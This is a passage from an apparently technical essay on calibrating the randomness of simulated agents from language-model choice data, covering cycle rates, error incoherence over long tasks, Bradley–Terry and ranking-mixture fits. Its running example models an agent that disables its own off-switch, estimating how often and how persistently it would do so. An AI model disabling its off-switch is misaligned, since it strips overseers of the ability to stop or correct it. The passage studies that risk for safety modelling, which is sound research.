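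A more accurate β would not correct this. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. With a high β, an agent that weighs both payoffs equally will usually contribute all ten tokens, because it counts each contribution as a gain. An agent that cares only about its own payoff loses half a token each time, so it will usually contribute nothing. If the weights estimated from the questionnaire are equal but the language model plays selfishly, raising the agent's β makes its behaviour less like the model's.

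Abels and colleagues had more success predicting choices in one game from choices in another. They instructed the models to adopt particular preferences, fitted preferences and noise to the models' choices in one game, and used the fitted values unchanged to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a near-perfect planner with the instructed preferences. The weights on money and the environment also agreed better between games than between the questionnaire and the games.

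These results suggest that a modeller should measure a language model's behaviour in tasks that resemble her simulation, but they don't show whether β itself carries over, because Abels and colleagues transferred preferences and noise together. A modeller who writes her own utility function and imports only β needs to know whether β would be the same in both settings if the preferences were held fixed. The between-game comparison also used a weak baseline, a near-perfect planner that gives almost no probability to suboptimal choices.

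### Mistakes over long tasks

Researchers can measure mistakes in execution most directly when a task has a right answer. Hägele and colleagues generally ran each task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right answer, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. The paper calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

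In their software tasks, the model has to fix a bug, and each automated test of its code scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes a test in 70% of runs, the average squared error is 0.3, of which 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance, so the incoherence is 70%. Two models that each pass half of all tests can differ in incoherence. It is 0 for a model that always fails the same half and 50% for one that passes each test in half of its runs.

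Incoherence rises with longer reasoning and more actions, and some of that rise may occur because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question or task, the longer runs were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes the incoherence, since a model that gets confused may also take longer to finish. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence.

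The effect also appeared on open-ended safety questions, which have no right answer. Hägele and colleagues converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning and found that these varied more for questions that led to longer reasoning. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every run. A modeller who studied off-switches with one-letter answers would miss any variation of this kind.

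Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent in action. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. But cycle rates fell with model size in Mazeika and colleagues' study, so a modeller who relied on them alone might expect a large model's remaining errors on hard tasks to be more consistent than they are.

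Incoherence can't replace β because it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model errs. A model with 10% error and 90% incoherence has the same variance, 9%, as a model with 45% error and 20% incoherence. The second model fails much more often, but its failures are easier to predict because they are mostly the same.

A fixed β may not reproduce the trend with length either. An agent that gets each step right 92.9% of the time, as before, gets all 20 steps right in 23% of runs. If a single pass-or-fail test requires every step to be right, the agent's incoherence is 93% in a one-step task but only 23% in a 20-step task, because an agent that fails in most runs is wrong on average, which counts as bias. Independent mistakes at each step therefore make the agent's failures look more consistent as the task gets longer, whereas the language models'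 failures became less consistent. Partial credit would weaken this effect, but letting small errors accumulate still may not make a simulated agent fail the way a language model does.

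## Setting a simulated agent's noise from the full choice data

A modeller who can question the language model, or get the raw answers from someone who has, can fit the agent directly to the choice frequencies instead of working backwards from a cycle rate. She can then compare the fitted agent with the language model and change the agent where the two disagree.

### Fit the frequencies and keep the uncertainty

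The first step is to fit a choice model to how often each option won in each pair, using answers sampled at the temperature the real model will use. Yee and Koh found that their estimates of language models' behavioural parameters were stable at decoding temperatures up to 0.7 and much noisier at 1.0, so they recommend 0.5 to 0.7. That range suits measuring a tendency such as loss aversion, where scatter is a nuisance. But β describes the scatter itself, so a lower temperature would remove part of what the modeller wants to measure.

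The modeller should also carry the uncertainty in the fit into her simulation. If a language model picks A over B in 73 of 100 answers, any gap between them from 0.55 to 1.44 logistic units is plausible. An agent facing two actions with this gap would take the worse one between 19% and 37% of the time. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview of simulations of disease, describes a Bayesian way to do this. Each parameter gets a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is given the data. The modeller can then run her simulation many times, drawing new values from the posterior for each run.

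A posterior reflects uncertainty only within the assumed model. Chawla and colleagues report a 95% interval of 4.86 to 4.91 for the effective number of rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas. This estimate looks precise only because their fit allows at most five rankings.

### Run the fitted agent through the questionnaire

Next, the modeller has the fitted agent answer the original questions and compares its choice frequencies with the language model's, pair by pair. Suppose the language model ranks its options A-B-C 70% of the time and C-B-A 30% of the time, and chooses A over B, and B over C, in 68.1% of answers and A over C in 69.9%. The 68.1% rate implies a gap of ln(0.681/0.319), or 0.76, between neighbours. The 69.9% rate implies a gap of 0.84 over two steps, or 0.42 per step, so no single β can fit both.

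| Pair | Language model | Best Bradley–Terry fit (x = 0.54) | Agent built from the cycle rate (x = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 68.1% | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| B over C | 68.1% | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| A over C | 69.9% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

A test of strong stochastic transitivity would miss this problem, because A beats C slightly more often than it beats B. The comparison can also miss it if there are few answers. With 20 answers per pair, a standard goodness-of-fit test would detect the mismatch only about 13% of the time, and it would need about 240 per pair to detect it 80% of the time. A questionnaire with many options makes the mismatch easier to detect, because the modeller can check whether choices between widely separated options are generally less lopsided than the fit predicts.

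Chawla and colleagues plotted predicted against observed frequencies for Qwen 3.6 35B on the car dilemmas, and their mixture of rankings matched the observed frequencies more closely than a single ranking with a lapse rate. It also helps to check which options cause the mismatch. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 13.8% of the triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. (An appendix gives an overall rate of 42%, apparently counted differently, but Denver stands out there too.) Raising the noise for every city would poorly represent confusion about a few of them.

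If the actions are quantities, such as how much stock to order, the modeller should compare the whole distributions of the agent's and the language model's choices. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the tasks from nine experiments on human business decisions. The models usually reproduced the effects found in people, but often not the spread of people's answers. A simulated agent could similarly match a language model's average order of 60 units but almost never order 20 or 100, as the language model sometimes does.

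### Add the missing structure

The third step is to add any structure to the agent that the noise parameter leaves out. If the language model's answers depend on which option comes first, the agent needs a position rule, and the simulator has to list the agent's actions in some order. If errors remain common even when the gap is very large, the agent needs a lapse rate. If choices between widely separated options are less lopsided than they should be, the agent may need several rankings.

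Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how to combine noise with a fixed tendency. Their agents maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior, a set of probabilities q that describes what they would do without thinking. For a single decision, this gives

P(action) ∝ q(action) × exp(β × utility)

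If q is the same for every action, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. If q gives the first option 20 times the weight of the second, the first gains about 3 units of log-odds, the size of the position bias in the earlier example.

Evans and Ganesh used q to explain data from an experiment in which students acted as competing firms and chose how much to produce. The students favoured round numbers such as 15 and 25, which were not especially profitable, so changing β could not reproduce the peaks at those numbers. Giving round numbers extra weight in q reproduced them. Evans and Ganesh made this change after seeing the data, so they left it out of their accuracy comparison. For the same reason, a modeller who adds structure to fix a mismatch should test it on pairs held out of the fit.

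Even a perfect fit may have the wrong structure. If p is the rate at which the ranking A-B-C alone would choose the first of two options, the 70/30 language model chooses it at a rate of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is exactly the lapse formula with a lapse rate of 0.6. A chooser with one ranking, gaps of 3 units, and a coin flip in 60% of its answers would therefore produce the same frequencies for every pair as the language model with two rankings, and more pairwise answers could not distinguish them. Their choices differ when all three options are available. The language model chooses B 5% of the time, while the chooser with lapses does so 22% of the time if it picks evenly among the three when it lapses.

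Economists face a similar problem when they model firms that enter and leave a market. In an example from *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026), the firms' observed choices can't determine every cost in the model, so a researcher has to fix one before estimating the rest. Versions of the model that fit the observed choices equally well can predict different behaviour when conditions change. The size of the error depends on which cost the researcher fixed.

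### Measure choices in similar tasks

The fourth step is to have the language model choose in tasks that resemble the simulation, with the same number of options and steps. In the 70/30 example, a hundred questions offering all three options would usually distinguish the possible explanations. The language model with two rankings should choose B about 5 times, the chooser with lapses about 22 times, and the best Bradley–Terry fit about 30 times.

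The modeller could also use longer tasks to measure how long a ranking lasts, by offering A and C at two successive decisions in one episode. The two choices will agree 99.5% of the time if the ranking lasts, but only 58% of the time if the model draws a new one for each decision. Agreement of 90% would imply a 0.77 probability that the ranking carries over rather than being redrawn. The choices might agree only because the model can see its earlier one, but this doesn't matter if the real system will also see its earlier actions.

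If the simulator can describe its situations in text, the modeller can put the language model into some episodes and record the situations it meets and the choices it makes. *Agent-Based Transport Model Calibration via Online Stochastic Batch Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach in MATSim, a simulation of people choosing how to travel. It records the travel times, costs and distances that agents face when they reconsider their plans, then uses them to fit the choice parameters separately from the simulation. If researchers know what real individuals chose, they can fit the parameters by maximum likelihood. The method assumes that conditions change very little between rounds of the simulation. An agent that disables its off-switch may greatly change its later situations, so the modeller would need to collect new choices after any major change to the simulator.

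Measuring in similar tasks takes more work than reusing an existing number, but it seems worthwhile because Abels and colleagues found that preferences changed between a questionnaire and games. Yee and Koh also measured loss aversion from gambles and from decisions about which investments to sell, and the two measures correlated at 0.42. One measure therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other, though Yee and Koh treat the correlation as evidence of coherence. Some of that agreement may come from the prompts, because the calculation includes simulated investors who were told to find losses particularly painful.

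If agents learn from each other in the simulator, the noise must be present while they learn. Evans and Ganesh illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A perfectly rational player chooses each move a third of the time, but the best reply to an opponent who always plays scissors is to play rock every time. An agent trained only against perfect opponents would never learn this, and adding noise to everyone's choices after training would not teach it.

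### Test the conclusion across several kinds of noise

The last step is to treat β as a range and check whether the simulation's conclusion holds across that range and different kinds of noise. The table shows this check for the 70/30 example, where A leaves the off-switch alone, B asks permission to disable it, and C disables it. As before, each episode has ten decisions with all three options available.

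| Agent | Chooses B (ask) | Chooses C at least once in ten decisions | Chooses C ten times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, x = 0.42 | 31% | 90% | 1 in 7 million |
| One ranking, x = 0.76 | 28% | 75% | 1 in 740 million |
| One ranking with gaps of 3, lapse rate of 0.6 | 22% | 89% | 1 in 9 million |
| Two rankings, drawn anew each time | 5% | 97% | 1 in 270,000 |
| Two rankings, carried over with probability 0.77 | 5% | 64% | 4% |
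| Two rankings, one for the whole episode | 5% | 32% | 18% |

The last four agents match the pairwise frequencies exactly, and the first two each match part of them. The modeller could report that agents like these often disable the switch at least once, since the lowest rate is 32%. To know whether they do so persistently, she would need to measure how long a ranking lasts.

### How other modellers calibrate noisy agents

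Modellers who calibrate bounded rationality often adjust the noise until the simulation matches observed outcomes. Evans and Ganesh used part of the data from each human experiment to fit their agents' average processing cost (which plays the role of 1/β) and its variation between agents, then tested the fit on the rest. In one experiment, two shops competed for limited stock. A rational shop would always request the maximum of 100 units, but the students in the experiment most often requested between 60 and 80. The typical prediction error was 0.33 for rational agents and 0.02 for the calibrated ones.

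The calibrated agents were also more accurate in the other experiments, and the best fit never had zero noise or identical agents. This is good evidence that noise improves such simulations, but weaker evidence that this kind of noise is correct, because the rational agents had no parameters to adjust. Evans and Ganesh calibrated separately for each environment, whereas the simple conversion uses a value from one setting in another.

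*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of search with a second learning system that adjusts the agents' processing costs. In a simulated market where producers try to predict prices, it reduced the average error in matching experimental prices from 0.013 to 0.005. But *Agent-Based Modelling* calls matching overall outputs a fairly weak form of calibration, because many sets of parameters can produce the same outputs. In the off-switch example, a modeller who matched only the average rate of disabling the switch would learn nothing about persistence. She may also have no real outcomes to match, particularly if she is studying a disaster that has not happened.

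Measuring behaviour separately avoids the need for outcome data. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, wanted to simulate the market for data, where most deals are secret. They gave language models thousands of choice tasks, estimated how prices and legal conditions affected the choices, and used the results to set the behaviour of simulated hospitals and AI companies in China. They reject setting the parameters by hand because it can introduce bias. Their method's weakness is that language models stand in for the people who run hospitals and companies. A modeller whose agents represent language models doesn't have this problem, although the models may still act differently from how they answer choice tasks.

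Yee and Koh likewise did not adjust the trend-following in their simulated market to match real prices. The correlation between simulated returns a few months apart was 0.18 with the language-model value of 0.88 and 0.12 with a human value of 0.60, compared with 0.14 in US data. Because two such different values gave results similarly close to the data, the market test does little to confirm either one. The simulated rational traders ignored trends, although the language models scored 0.44 even when prompted to be rational investors.

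### Is the simple conversion good enough?

A modeller could reasonably object that this is too much work for a rough simulation. A single β is easy for readers to understand and question, and with only one parameter she can rerun the simulation at ten different values in an afternoon. Economists often skip such checks because their models take too long to estimate. Jørgensen (2020), in *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*, proposes a quick way to measure how much a result depends on the parameters a modeller has fixed. He applied it to a well-known study of why people save and found that some of its estimates were sensitive to the fixed parameters.

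But varying β covers only one kind of noise. In the off-switch example, an agent with a single ranking is most likely to choose C ten times running when β is 0, and even then the chance is only 1 in 59,000. If the language model keeps one ranking for the whole episode, the true chance is 18%, so no non-negative value of β would reveal the risk. Varying β works much better for the chance of choosing C at least once, because it produces every value from 0% to 98%, including the correct 32%. A sweep can therefore be enough for some questions, but the modeller can't tell which ones by varying β alone.

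The simple conversion from cycle rate to β is easier to justify when the simulation reproduces the conditions of the questionnaire. For example, a researcher might simulate a panel of language-model judges that compare the same kinds of items, with the same prompt, the same number of answers per pair, and a new conversation for each question. Differences in units, menus and persistence then matter much less, and an agent fitted to the cycle rate will produce about the right number of cycles. If the researcher has the choice frequencies, it is better to sample the judges' answers directly from them and use β only for pairs missing from the data.

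If a published cycle rate is all she has, using it to choose the middle of a wide range is better than guessing, provided she states what she assumed about the spacing of the options, the number of repeats and the treatment of ties. Readers need those assumptions to understand how she arrived at a single number.

### The cost of a more realistic agent

A richer model has more parameters and needs more data. For 50 items, a Bradley–Terry model has 49 free scores, while a mixture of five rankings, each with its own lapse rate, has 254 free parameters.

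When Chawla and colleagues simulated data from known mixtures of rankings, they recovered a single ranking almost perfectly. With five rankings, they recovered the order of the items but not always their exact scores, and they consistently underestimated the lapse rates. An agent built from such a fit would be too reliable when the stakes are high. They describe the method as accurate for up to four rankings, but the main simulations they list used one, two, three and five. Accuracy also fell when lapses dominated the answers, or when there were many similar rankings. They also say their method can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from a single ranking whose errors are correlated across comparisons.

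Collecting answers to all four questionnaires took about half an hour with Qwen 2.5 14B and 89 hours with Qwen 3.6 35B, which reasons before answering. Fitting each mixture took up to 24 hours on four processor cores, and testing the mixtures on held-out pairs multiplied the work by five.

Measuring persistence takes many episodes because a ranking that lasts a whole episode provides only one draw, however many decisions the episode contains. Estimating a 30% weight to within five percentage points would take about 320 episodes.
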